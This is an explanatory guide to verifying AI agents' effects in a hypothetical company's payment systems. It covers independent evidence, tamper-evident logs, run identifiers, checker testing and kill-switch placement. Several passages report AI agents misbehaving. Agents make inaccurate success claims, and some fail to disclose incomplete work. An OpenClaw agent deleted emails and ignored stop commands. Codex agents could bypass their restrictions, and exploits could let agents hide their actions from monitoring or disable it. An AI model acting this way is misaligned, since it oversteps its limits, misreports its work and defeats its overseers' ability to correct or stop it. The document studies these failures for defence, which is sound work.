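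Invariants, statements that must remain true whatever the agent does, catch some of those errors. For example, a ledger's total debits must equal its total credits. A correct merge should also leave the number of invoices and the total amount owed to all suppliers unchanged. An agent that loses an invoice while merging two records breaks this invariant, but one that moves the invoice to the wrong supplier does not. A balanced ledger is also weak evidence that payments are correct, because a duplicate payment adds the same amount to debits and credits.

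A person should decide whether two records belong to the same supplier. The invented company can have the agent work on a copy of the supplier database and let a clerk accept the changes before they reach the original. The clerk's list of changes should come from a comparison of the two databases, since a list written by the agent could leave some out. The clerk will still miss errors that the list doesn't show. If it shows only names and addresses, the clerk could accept a change that merges the records of two companies with the same name and address but different bank accounts.

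## Gathering evidence that the agent does not control

To compare an agent's work with the expected effects, a company needs evidence of what happened. Evidence is independent if the agent could neither produce nor alter it. An agent's own report is therefore not independent, but a bank statement is, provided the checker gets it from the bank and not from a folder where the agent can edit files.

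### What auditors count as reliable evidence

Financial auditors have a similar problem, because they cannot simply accept a company's own account of its finances. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence only from inside it, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. The international counterpart, ISA 500, follows similar principles.

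Under the PCAOB's standard, answers from a company's staff are never enough on their own to show that a control works. An agent's answers deserve no more weight. Under the same standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so asking the example agent three times whether it paid invoice 1043 adds almost nothing to asking once.

A newer paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to its auditor, such as a downloaded bank statement. The auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either test the information for changes or test the controls that protect it. According to PCAOB (2025), the rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The rule binds only external auditors, but the invented company has the same reason to ask who could have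 edited a statement file between the bank and the checker.

### Six sources of evidence

The table starts with the source that the agent controls most and ends with the one it controls least.

| Source | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Whatever the agent overlooked, misread or left out | None |
| The tool's response | Later events, and faults in the tool itself | Storage for the traces |
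| A fresh read under separate credentials | Changes that someone has since reversed, and records that the checker did not look up | A second set of credentials and a query for each item |
| Snapshots before and after the run | Changes reversed between the snapshots, and who made each change | Storage, and time to copy and compare |
| The database's change log | Data that the agent only read, and effects outside the database | Setup, storage and upkeep |
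| Confirmation from an outside party | Anything that party does not know | Waiting time and the other party's effort |

A tool's response is better evidence than the agent's own report because the payment application, not the model, produces it. To preserve that advantage, the company has to store the response somewhere the agent cannot write to.

In a fresh read, the checker looks up invoice 1043 in the payment application after the run, using read-only credentials that the agent does not have. It should query the application directly, because a check that uses the agent's tool will have the same gap if the tool returns an incomplete list. The checker also has to repeat the read later, in case a bank returns the transfer.

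A snapshot is a copy of the data at one moment. The invented company can copy its supplier database before and after a run and have a program compare the copies record by record, which takes little time for 900 suppliers. The comparison can reveal changes that nobody would think to look up, such as a new account number for a supplier unrelated to the run. But if a clerk edits records during the run, the clerk's changes appear alongside the agent's. Copying a large ledger for each of 200 invoices would also be wasteful, so the company might copy the ledger once a day and accept that each snapshot mixes the effects of many runs.

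Reading the change log avoids repeated copying and also catches changes that are later reversed. Most business databases write each change to a transaction log so they can restore the data after a crash. Change data capture software reads this log and turns each completed change into an event that gives the record, the new values and the time. Some databases include the old values only if an administrator turns this on. If the hypothetical agent replaces a supplier's account number and later restores it, the log contains both edits.

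Change data capture needs maintenance. Some databases keep log entries until the capture software has read them, so the disk can fill up if the software stalls. An administrator can usually switch the capture off, so the agent must not have administrator rights. Vendors of cloud applications often give customers no access to the underlying database. A company that uses such an application has to rely on the vendor's audit log and should find out which changes that log leaves out.

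The last source is a confirmation, which the PCAOB defines as a direct written communication from an outside party in response to the auditor's request. The invented company's bank can confirm that €4,800 left the account and give the recipient's account number, but it can't tell whether invoice 1043 was genuine. Only the supplier can say whether the account is its own and whether the money settled the right invoice. The company should contact the supplier using details the agent could not have edited, and receive the answer in a mailbox the agent cannot use.

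Fresh reads, snapshots and change logs all come from the company's own systems, so they are about equally independent if the agent cannot interfere with any of them. They differ mainly in how much they capture. If a system contains a false entry, such as a stranger's account number in the supplier database, all three will reproduce it.

The invented company doesn't need to check every payment against every source. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor might examine every item when the check can be automated, for example, and may also select items that are large, unusual or especially risky. The company could have a program check all 200 daily payments against the ledger, the change log and the bank statement, and ask suppliers for confirmation only when an account number is new or has changed. It could not conclude from those confirmations that the other account numbers are correct, because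 the standard does not allow auditors to project results from hand-picked items to the rest.

### Why access to the facts matters more than a second opinion

A company could instead pay for a better judge, for example a stronger model that reads everything the agent wrote. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared such a judge with self-evaluation and with a check that had access to the actual result.

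In Park and Choi's experiment, an agent tried to increase the number of people who signed up through a web app. Each run had six rounds. In each round, the agent changed the pages and an evaluator accepted or rejected the change; after a rejection, the software restored the last accepted version. A program used four features of the pages, including their size and the number of steps, to calculate how many simulated users would sign up. To make sure the agent could not reach this program, Park and Choi had the agent try to fetch a secret text from the program's network before every run, and started the run only if the attempt failed.

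They tested three evaluators in three runs each, using the same agent throughout.

| Evaluator | Evidence it used | Changes accepted | Accepted changes without a gain | The same share in the control task | Average sign-ups at the end (33.3 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own account | 18 of 18 | 56% | 50% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model as judge | The agent's summary, the full files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts | 9 of 18 | 44% | 0% | 86.7 |
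| Outside check | The calculated number of sign-ups | 8 of 18 | 0% by definition | 0% by definition | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in every round, so its claims did not show which changes had worked. The judge was more critical, but four of the nine changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected three of eight real improvements. In one round it approved a new headline section with a list of benefits, which looked like good practice, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too large. The judge could work out the page's size from the files, but not how much size mattered to these users.

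In the control task, the agent had to meet five written requirements, such as an email field and exactly three sign-up steps. Anyone with the files could check these, so the judge had effectively the same information as the outside check. The judge accepted only changes that brought a gain, and its disadvantage disappeared even though the model was the same.

The outside check was bound to score 0%, because it accepted only changes that raised the measured result. The judge's results in the two tasks are more informative, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, since counting five listed features is easier than predicting how users will behave. The experiment was a small pilot with one agent model, and the results depend on how strongly Park and Choi made each page feature affect sign-ups. They also changed their measure after registering it. The registered measure counted only accepted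 changes with exactly zero effect, and all three evaluators scored 0% on it in the main task. The new measure also counts harmful changes, which is sensible, but the change is another reason to treat the figures as exploratory.

Even so, the experiment supports giving a checker access to the relevant facts before paying for a more capable one. A second model that reads the trace of the €4,800 payment finds the word "accepted", while a simple program with access to the bank statement can detect that the money came back. Lu similarly points out that when several supervisors assess an agent's proposed actions, they may all rely on the same incorrect information, so their agreement does not establish that an action is safe.

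The check must also measure the right facts. In one round, the agent removed the email verification step for users. The judge rejected the change because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups, but the program recorded a gain because it counted seven more sign-ups. Similarly, a check that only counted paid invoices would record a success if the invented agent paid a fraudulent one.

Park and Choi also ran a version in which the agent received only the outside check's decision to accept or reject a change, without the sign-up figures. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent received the figures. Three runs are too few to rule out a difference, but the result suggests that a company can keep the details of its checks from the agent with little loss in performance. Lu similarly recommends that, when developers test AI systems, monitoring software send its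 findings to people through a separate channel and never write them to storage that the agent can reach, because an agent may change its behaviour if it detects that it is being monitored.

A company can test whether its evidence is separate from the agent much as Park and Choi did. Someone uses the invented agent's credentials to try to edit the stored traces, the change log and the folder with the bank statements, and every attempt should fail.

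### Records that reveal tampering

The basic protection for a log is append-only storage, which lets a program add entries but not change or delete earlier ones. Some storage services can also lock entries for a fixed period, so that even an administrator cannot remove them. The company chooses the period, subject to any legal duty to retain logs. Park and Choi recommend append-only records for agents that run for long periods, but their experiment did not test this recommendation.

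If someone gets around the lock, the altered entries may look normal, but a hash chain makes the alteration detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and any small change gives a completely different one. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

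Here are three entries from the invented company's payment log. The hashes are also invented, and are much shorter than real SHA-256 hashes, which have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, invoice 1043, €4,800 | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 09:02, invoice 1044, €1,250 | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 09:05, invoice 1045, €960 | 7c20 | e94b |

If someone changes €4,800 to €480 in entry 1, the checker recalculates the hash and gets 51d8 instead of a3f1, which shows that the entry has changed. A more careful intruder would also replace a3f1 with 51d8 in entry 1. But entry 2 contains a3f1 as its previous hash, so the intruder must update entry 2 as well. That changes entry 2's hash, so the intruder must then update entry 3.

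The whole chain is then consistent again, but it ends in 02fa instead of e94b. The checker can detect the forgery only if it has kept a copy of e94b somewhere the intruder could not reach. Without that copy, it would also miss a deletion from the end of the log, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves. The example company could send the latest hash to its external auditor every hour. An intruder could still rewrite entries made since the last message without detection, but not earlier ones.

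To check one old entry in a hash chain, the checker needs all the entries after it up to the next saved hash. A Merkle tree requires much less data. The program calculates a hash for each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and calculates a new hash for each pair. It repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the hashes of entries 1 and 2 produce one combined hash, those of entries 3 and 4 produce another, and these two produce the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. The checker uses these and entry 3 to calculate the root, then compares the result with a root it has saved. For a log of about a million entries, the operator needs to supply only 20 hashes.

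Certificate Transparency uses such trees for the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Public logs record the certificates and sign their current root. Anyone can request a proof that a certificate is in a log, or that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, unchanged. Users of a log also need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different people different versions of the log.

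At 200 payments a day, the invented company could check an ordinary hash chain from beginning to end in a few seconds. A Merkle tree would be worth the extra work if outsiders had to check individual entries without seeing the others, for example if each supplier wanted proof of its own payments.

Both methods show whether someone altered the log, but they cannot show whether someone failed to record an entry, because that leaves no gap in the chain. Certificate Transparency addresses this problem through browsers rather than through the tree. Major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises from log operators to include it, which gives websites a strong reason to use logged certificates. The invented company could similarly have its payment application refuse any order without a receipt from the log, but payments would then stop whenever the log was down.

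Hashes also do not show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If an entry records that the agent paid the right supplier but the money went to a stranger's account, the hash chain will protect that false entry as well as it protects the others.

### Tying each change to one agent and one person

Evidence of a change is of limited use if the company can't tell who made it, for example because the agent works under a clerk's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, proposes credentials that identify both the agent and the person who delegated the work.

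A widely used type of access token can identify the agent in a field named "act", short for actor, and the person in another field. A gateway, a program that checks every request before it reaches an application, reads the token and logs both identifiers. For invoice 1043, the log would show that the invoice agent submitted the payment on behalf of a particular clerk.

Older applications may not support such tokens. South suggests that the gateway can exchange the token for the simple key that the application uses. The application's own log will then contain only the key, so the company needs a way to match this log with the gateway's.

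A run identifier can link each change an agent makes to the run that caused it. The software that starts a run creates a unique identifier, and the programs behind the agent's tools add it to everything they write, including payment orders, edited supplier records, email headers and the settings of scheduled jobs. A subagent gets its own identifier and that of the run that started it. The model should not supply the identifier, because it could leave it out or make one up, as agents sometimes did with idempotency keys in Li's tests.

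The identifier has to fit the fields of every system it passes through. For instance, the sender's reference in a euro transfer holds 35 characters, but a standard universally unique identifier has 36 with its hyphens. Without them, it fits and can appear on the bank statement, so the company can match a line on the statement to one run.

Each agent needs its own identity. If several agents shared one, the company could not tell them apart in the logs or revoke one agent's credentials without cutting off the others. Agents that work for a whole team raise another problem. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent that acts for several people with different permissions. The invented accounts department can avoid this by starting a separate run for each clerk's invoices. When a timer starts the run, the delegating person could be whoever approved the schedule.

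### How much of the activity the records cover

Even a company with advanced monitoring may not record everything its agents do. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI monitors its own agents for misbehaviour. The two employees wanted to know what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They worked at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, read its code and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers.

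Their best-known result is that 75% to 94% of certain agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. According to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, this estimate covers only agents' internal traffic through the Responses API, the interface software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models, and only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. It does not cover OpenAI's customers. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* omits the Responses API restriction, so the figure appears to cover all internal traffic from these models.

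The figure also measures only how much of the traffic was eligible, not how much the monitor examined or how much misbehaviour it would have noticed. The range reflects the evaluators' uncertainty, which Cross describes as substantial in both directions, so the true share could lie outside it. If the range is right, 6% to 25% of this traffic was not eligible.

Monitoring covered 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI itself had put the unmonitored share of traffic at less than 0.1%, according to an IT Brief Australia account of how the company monitors its internal coding agents. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because they may refer to different periods and definitions. To avoid this ambiguity, a company should state which traffic a coverage figure includes.

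Monitoring with high coverage is of little use if an agent can turn it off. CNA reports that the evaluators found an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from monitoring, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this claim.

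All these findings describe the system on or before July 21. OpenAI was already expanding it at the time, and Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the exercise did not establish the expanded system's coverage. Outsiders also cannot check how the evaluators reached their estimate. The full report has 61 pages, but according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

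The invented company can measure the coverage of its traces more easily, because the payment application counts orders independently of the harness. If the application lists 203 orders under the agent's credentials in one day and the company finds matching tool calls in its traces for 200 of them, coverage is about 98.5%. If the company had counted only the orders in its traces, it would have checked 200 of 200 and reported 100%.

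### Working back from changed records

To find the cause of the three other orders, the checker has to start from the changed records and look for the tool call behind each one. A payment made without a tool call never appears in the traces, so a check that starts there would miss it. The PCAOB similarly distinguishes tests for overstatement from tests for understatement, because a check that can find recorded payments that never happened may miss those that nobody recorded.

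The checker collects every change for the day: events from the database's change log, debits from the bank, outgoing messages from the mail server, and new entries in the job scheduler and the list of user permissions. It then uses the credentials and run identifiers to match each change to a tool call, and keeps the changes that have no match.

In the invented company, the first unmatched order has the identifier of the previous day's run. The agent scheduled a job in that run, and the job made the payment after the agent finished. The second has the same run identifier and invoice number as another order, so it is probably a duplicate from a retry. The third was made with the agent's credentials but has no run identifier. Something used those credentials without going through the payment tool, and the company should treat this case as the most urgent because it may still be possible to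 make payments that way.

An agent's changes may also appear under someone else's name. Evaluators at OpenAI found a way Codex agents could, in principle, bypass their restrictions and take any action available to the user running them. The checker can look for changes made under a clerk's login while the clerk was not at work, and ask clerks to confirm a sample of the changes under their names.

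This method finds effects only in the systems the checker searches. The company should therefore base its list of systems to search on the access rights of the agent's credentials, which include places its instructions never mention. Some effects don't change any of the company's records. For example, if the agent copies confidential supplier data to an outside website, the change log contains nothing because the agent only read the data. A log of network connections from the machine that runs the agent would at least show which outside systems it contacted and how much data it sent.

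## Comparing report, records and state, and testing the checker

For each run, the invented company now has the agent's report, the trace, and evidence, which the agent could not alter, of the state of the company's systems. The checker compares all three with the specification written before the run. Only the state of the systems can show that the work is correct. The report and the trace help the company find the cause when the work is incorrect.

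### The comparison step by step

1. Collect the specification, the report, the trace and the evidence of state. If a source is missing or incomplete, record that.
2. Match them by run identifier. List separately any change that has no identifier or matches no tool call.
3. Wait until any delayed change should have appeared, then read the state again.
4. Compare the state with every line of the specification and every claim in the report, and classify each mismatch.
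5. Accept the run, repair the error, escalate the case to a person, or stop the agent.

Li shows that the checker's waiting time must cover two delays. An order may still be on its way to the payment application, and the ledger may take a while to show a payment already executed. If the invented company's orders arrive within 10 minutes and its ledger lags by up to 2 minutes, the checker must wait 12 minutes after submission before it can treat a payment missing from the ledger as not made. In 123 of Li's runs with late requests, the agent waited at least a minute before resending the request, and all 123 ended with a duplicate. Almost all of these agents had allowed for the lag in the records but not for the time the request could spend in transit. A safe wait depends on the maximum transit time, which few services publish.

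Checking the final state only once can also miss errors. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes a file that was correct when a retry finished and correct again once all requests had ended, but empty in between, because the delayed first attempt erased the content and then rewrote it. A late attempt can also overwrite newer data. Suppose the invented agent sets a supplier's payment term to 30 days, gets no response, retries successfully and later changes the term to 14 days. If the first attempt arrives after that, the term goes back to 30 days. The checker should therefore read the change log as well as the final record, and check both again once no request is outstanding.

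The checker should record payments as provisional until the period for bank returns has ended.

### What to do with each mismatch

| Mismatch | Example from the invented company | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed and absent | The agent reported a payment, but the ledger and the bank statement contain none after the full waiting time | Submit the payment again with the same idempotency key |
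| Present and unclaimed | The bank statement lists a payment of €960 that appears in no report | Escalate; stop the agent if nobody can explain the payment |
| Duplicated | The agent reported one payment of €4,800, but the bank statement lists two | Ask the bank to recall the second payment; look for the same fault in other runs |
| Wrong value | The money went to an account that the supplier never confirmed | Escalate; hold further payments to that account |
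| Undecided | The payment application does not respond | Do not pay again or start dependent work; check again at a set time, then escalate |

An undecided case must never count as passed. A checker can break this rule unnoticed. If the bank statement fails to load, a test for "no more than one debit of €4,800" finds no debits and passes. The checker should first confirm that the statement is complete, for instance by adding the day's entries to the opening balance and comparing the result with the closing balance.

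EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues' system, classifies a result as indeterminate if it cannot establish that it saw every relevant change, even when all the changes it saw match. Any step that depends on the result then has to wait, so the agent in the invented company would not yet send the supplier a payment notice. *KedgeFlow* (2026) describes a similarly cautious control system for company agents. When a response is lost, the system records the outcome as unknown and does not restore the allowance that the action used. If the invented agent may pay out €50,000 a day, a €4,800 payment whose outcome is unknown would still count against that limit.

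In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested a program that checks the state after an unclear response and repeats the request only if the effect is absent. The check can return true, false or unknown. In one task, the agent had to record an invoice, and the check compared the invoice number and amount because a record can exist without the required fields. At the highest fault rate, the share of runs with a duplicate in this task fell from 76% to 20%. The tests used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, with simulated tools and only 25 runs per setting. If the state is still unknown when the retries run out, the program returns "failure". For payments, "undecided" would be safer, because a clerk who reads "failure" may pay the invoice again.

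The strongest models in Li's tests created duplicates less often when a service offered no way to look up a result (13% of runs with faults) than when it did (about 30%). Without a lookup, they asked a simulated human operator, who knew the answer, in 87% of runs. When they had a lookup, they usually trusted it, even when a delayed request could not have appeared there yet.

The checker can accept a run automatically if every line matches and no change is unexplained. Repair suits an isolated error with a known cause, such as a paid invoice that the ledger still lists as open. A repair is also a change, so it needs its own specification and check. If the answer depends on judgment or on someone outside the company, a person should decide. The company should stop the agent if the fault could recur before anyone corrects it, for example if two runs pay the same unconfirmed account. It should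 write down these conditions in advance, along with who may order the stop.

### How checks affect the agent's own claims

An agent's reports can also improve if its tools let it check the state. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, measured this with three models: Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tools in these tests sometimes reported success when the requested state did not exist, or failure when it did. Each model worked on each task with and without the ability to check the postcondition against the actual state. The starting state and the fault were the same in both conditions. A final claim counted as incorrect if it disagreed with the stored state.

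The share of incorrect final claims was 27.78 percentage points lower with the check (95% interval 18.06 to 37.50), a net reduction of 40 incorrect claims over 144 matched pairs.

The reduction was 0.4792 for DeepSeek, 0.3542 for Qwen and zero for GPT. GPT received the same evidence and could use it, but its final reports were already cautious enough to avoid the incorrect claims the test targeted. Wang concludes that a cautious model can partly substitute for a check. A company should not rely on this, because caution in one kind of task may not carry over to another. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, GPT-5.6 models usually did not disclose that a review was incomplete.

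In another 27 pairs, the agent's action had only partly succeeded but the tool's response overstated the result. The check lowered the share of incorrect claims in these pairs by 0.5185. Wang caused all these faults on purpose, mostly in simulated systems, so the figures estimate how much a check helps when such a fault occurs, but not how often one occurs in a company.

### Planting errors to test a checker

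A check only helps if it is correct. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of tau-bench, explains that faults in a checker stay hidden because every run uses the checker without testing it. Software developers usually address this problem with mutation testing, in which they introduce a known error and see whether the tests detect it.

Abrich did this with the checkers of AppWorld and of WorkArena, a test in which agents fill in forms and order items in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich edited correct runs by hand to plant one error in each. Some edits left out work or changed a value, while others added a change nobody had requested. Abrich also gave each checker correct runs of the wrong task. When a checker passed an edited run, Abrich counted it as a checker error only if separate evidence of the resulting state confirmed the wrong effect.

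| Planted error | AppWorld | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | Rejected 168 of 168 | Rejected 84 of 93; the other 9 were harmless because the form's default value was already correct |
| Unrequested change | Rejected 9 of 48; passed 6 confirmed duplicates; in the other 33, the repeat added no counted change | Passed 36 of 36 |
| Correct run of a task that differs in one detail | Rejected 43 of 43 | Rejected 75 of 75 |

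The AppWorld edits covered 48 tasks, three variants of each of 16 templates. To add an unrequested change, Abrich repeated the last write in each correct run. All six confirmed duplicates came from two templates. In one, the agent had to request money from coworkers who had not paid for a dinner. The edited run sent four requests instead of three. The checker matched new requests by recipient, so the duplicate went into the same entry as the original. In the other template, the edited run added the same song to a queue twice, but the checker compared only which songs were in the queue.

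Abrich repaired both checkers with count assertions, lines of code that require an exact number of new records. One requires exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money, and the other requires the queue to grow by the requested number of songs. The repaired checkers rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original checkers had passed. In one of these, the agent had started playing music without being asked, which the count assertion was not designed to catch.

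In WorkArena, the edited runs filled in a form field that the task did not mention. Of 84 planned pairs of edited and correct runs, 36 were usable, and they covered two of the four forms. When Abrich called the checker once after submission, it passed all 36 edited runs. The checker relies on a script in the web page to note changes to other fields, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the note.

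Checking after every field only partly helped. The checker then caught extra fields that the run filled first and extra drop-down menus that it filled last. It still passed all eight runs that ended by filling an extra text field or link to another record, probably because the browser registers such a change only when the user leaves the field. When Abrich stored the note outside the page, the checker rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. A company's checker could have the same weakness if it kept its list of changes in the harness's memory and the harness restarted before the check.

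Abrich designed the hand-written edits after reading the checkers' source code, so these results are not error rates. For example, 6 passes in 48 runs do not mean that AppWorld's checkers miss one error in eight. Variants of a template almost always received the same verdict, so the six duplicates are evidence of only two gaps. Abrich has a commercial interest as head of a company that develops tools for checking automated actions, but the code and evidence are public.

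Tests of a checker can contain errors too. An earlier version of Abrich's own software replaced the serial number that the checker expected with the one the software had entered, so nine wrong records appeared to match. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) examines a similar fault in software tests that calculate the expected value with the code they are testing. Any error in that code changes both values, so the test still passes. The invented company would have this problem if its checker and payment tool used the same function to read the amount from an invoice, because a misplaced decimal point would appear in both amounts.

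### A routine for the company's own checker

The invented company can test its checker in a copy of its systems that has no connection to the bank. It starts with correct runs, which the checker must accept. Someone who did not write the checker then deliberately plants one error, called a seeded error, in each run.

Suppose the tester introduces ten kinds of error, each on four invoices. In five, the payment is missing, repeated, for the wrong amount, sent to the wrong account or booked to the wrong invoice. Three are unrequested changes: a second email, a job scheduled for the next day, and an account number that the agent replaces and later restores. In the ninth, the simulated bank returns a transfer after two days, and in the tenth, the bank's statement fails to load. The tester confirms separately that each error changed something, since many of Abrich's repeated writes may have had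 no effect. An error counts as caught if the checker does not accept the run, so "undecided" is the correct result when the statement fails to load.

Suppose the checker catches 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%. Wilson's formula, a standard method for shares from small samples, gives a range for the true detection rate. With p as the share caught, n as the number of errors and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the limits are

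(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.9 and n = 40, this is (0.948 ± 0.105)/1.096, or about 77% to 96%.

The interval assumes that the 40 errors are independent and resemble those that will occur in practice. If the four misses are all account numbers that the agent replaced and restored, the test has in effect shown that the checker catches nine kinds of error out of ten. The interval for 9 out of 10 is about 60% to 98%. Neither interval accounts for errors that the tester didn't think of. The company should therefore record which errors the checker missed as well as the percentage it caught. Misses like these suggest that the checker compares snapshots and needs the change log.

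Checkers miss faults for different reasons, which need different repairs. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports a test in which a program altered the tools in a small artificial example. The checker missed 225 of the 229 alterations that changed a tool's behaviour. In 119 cases no rule covered the alteration, in 86 a rule did, but the test never created the situation that would reveal the fault, and in 20 the checker crashed. The miss rate is a poor guide to other checkers, but a company can sort its own misses in the same way. It can then add a line to the specification where no rule applies, test more situations where a rule exists but the fault was not revealed, and make the checker return "undecided" when it crashes.

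After repairing the checker, the company reruns all the seeded errors and all the correct runs. It should also keep some errors secret from the people who repair the checker, because a perfect score on known errors may only show that they fixed those. The correct runs reveal false alarms. If the checker rejected 2 of 40 correct runs, that rate would produce about 10 false alarms a day at 200 payments a day, and clerks might start to ignore its alarms. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the checker, the specification template or one of the systems the checker reads.

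### How many payments to check

A program can check all 200 daily payments against the records, so the company needs to sample only for checks that require a person, such as whether the goods on an invoice arrived. If each check takes a clerk five minutes, checking 200 invoices would take nearly 17 hours.

Suppose 4 of the 200 payments are wrong and the clerk checks 60 at random. The clerk finds none of them only if all four are among the 140 unchecked payments. The first wrong payment is unchecked with probability 140/200, the next with probability 139/199, and so on:

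(140 × 139 × 138 × 137) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.24

The clerk therefore has a chance of about 76% of finding at least one.

| Payments checked | Clerk's time | Chance of finding at least one of 4 wrong payments | Chance of finding a single wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7 hours | 35% | 10% |
| 60 | 5 hours | 76% | 30% |
| 105 | 8.8 hours | 95% | 53% |
| 150 | 12.5 hours | 99.6% | 75% |

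These figures assume that the clerk recognises every wrong payment in the sample. If the clerk recognises only 90% of them, the 76% falls to about 72%. A sample of 60 contains on average only 1.2 of the 4 wrong payments, so when the clerk finds one, the company should check the other 140 payments for the rest.

A random sample gives a €90 payment and a €90,000 payment the same chance of selection. If only the €90,000 payment is wrong, a sample of 60 misses it 70% of the time. The company should check every high-value payment. Suppose 20 of the day's payments are above €10,000 or go to a new account. The clerk can check all 20 and a random 40 of the other 180, which takes the same five hours as a random sample of 60. If all four wrong payments are among the 180, the chance of finding at least one drops from 76% to 64%, but the clerk checks every large payment. This is worthwhile if one large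 error would cost more than several small ones.

Irreversible effects also need full checks, whatever their value. If a sample shows that the agent has been entering the wrong payment terms, the company can correct every affected record, including those outside the sample. It cannot take back confidential emails sent to the wrong recipients. The company should draw the sample after the run and take the amounts and accounts from the bank statement, so that the agent cannot influence which payments the clerk sees.

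### Checks that must come before the action

Even a full check comes too late if it runs after an irreversible effect. Some databases can hold changes open until EffectMatch has checked them, but many outside services cannot. If EffectMatch controls all access to such a service, it can build the request itself from the approved list, so the agent cannot add anything, and then look up the result.

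A checker that inspects only the agent's command can miss wrong changes to the database. In 27 runs on three database tasks, Zhang and colleagues left the command unchanged but made the database add, omit or alter a record when it executed the command. A rule that examined only the command accepted all 27 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected them all because it examined the changes before they became permanent.

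A check before the action can also block correct work. In a larger test with 618 correct runs, a simpler system that discarded all changes after any tool error blocked 21 of them because the agents had met an error and recovered. EffectMatch accepted all 618. But it had saved results from earlier correct runs to compare against, and a company may not have equally reliable results.

In the invented company, the program behind the payment tool compares each payment with the specification just before submitting the order. If it cannot reach the list of confirmed accounts, it holds the payment and alerts a clerk.

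## Choosing where the kill switch acts

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her emails and continued when she told it to stop. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her February 23 post, which says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but that figure comes from an AI-generated summary. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop.

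According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue suspected her real inbox was too large. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills the model's context window, the agent compresses the earlier conversation so that it can continue. Yue said this compression dropped the instruction to ask first. That would explain the unapproved deletions, but not why her later commands had no effect.

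A message asking an agent to stop is more text for the model to read, so it works only if the harness delivers it while the work is still going on and the model then acts on it. Some harnesses hold new messages until the model has finished its current series of tool calls. Either condition can fail even if the agent obeyed every such request in tests, so a request can't serve as a kill switch.

### Where a stop can act

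A company can try to stop an agent at seven points, from the conversation with the model to the machine that runs the harness. The times in the table are rough engineering estimates, measured from when the stop order reaches each point.

| Where the stop acts | What stops | What can continue | How long it takes | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Whatever the model agrees to stop | Everything | Unpredictable | A way to send messages during a run |
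| Harness | New model requests and tool calls in that run | Tool calls under way; programs and jobs outside the harness | Usually until the current step ends; indefinitely if the harness hangs | A stop command that the harness checks between steps |
| Model inference | New output from the model | Tool calls in a reply the harness already has; scripts; scheduled jobs | Until the next request, plus the lifetime of any cached permission | An identifier on every request, and a checkpoint in front of the model |
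| Tool gateway | New tool calls that pass through it | Requests it has already forwarded; tools on a vendor's servers; any direct route to an application | Until the next call, plus the lifetime of any cached permission | No route around the gateway |
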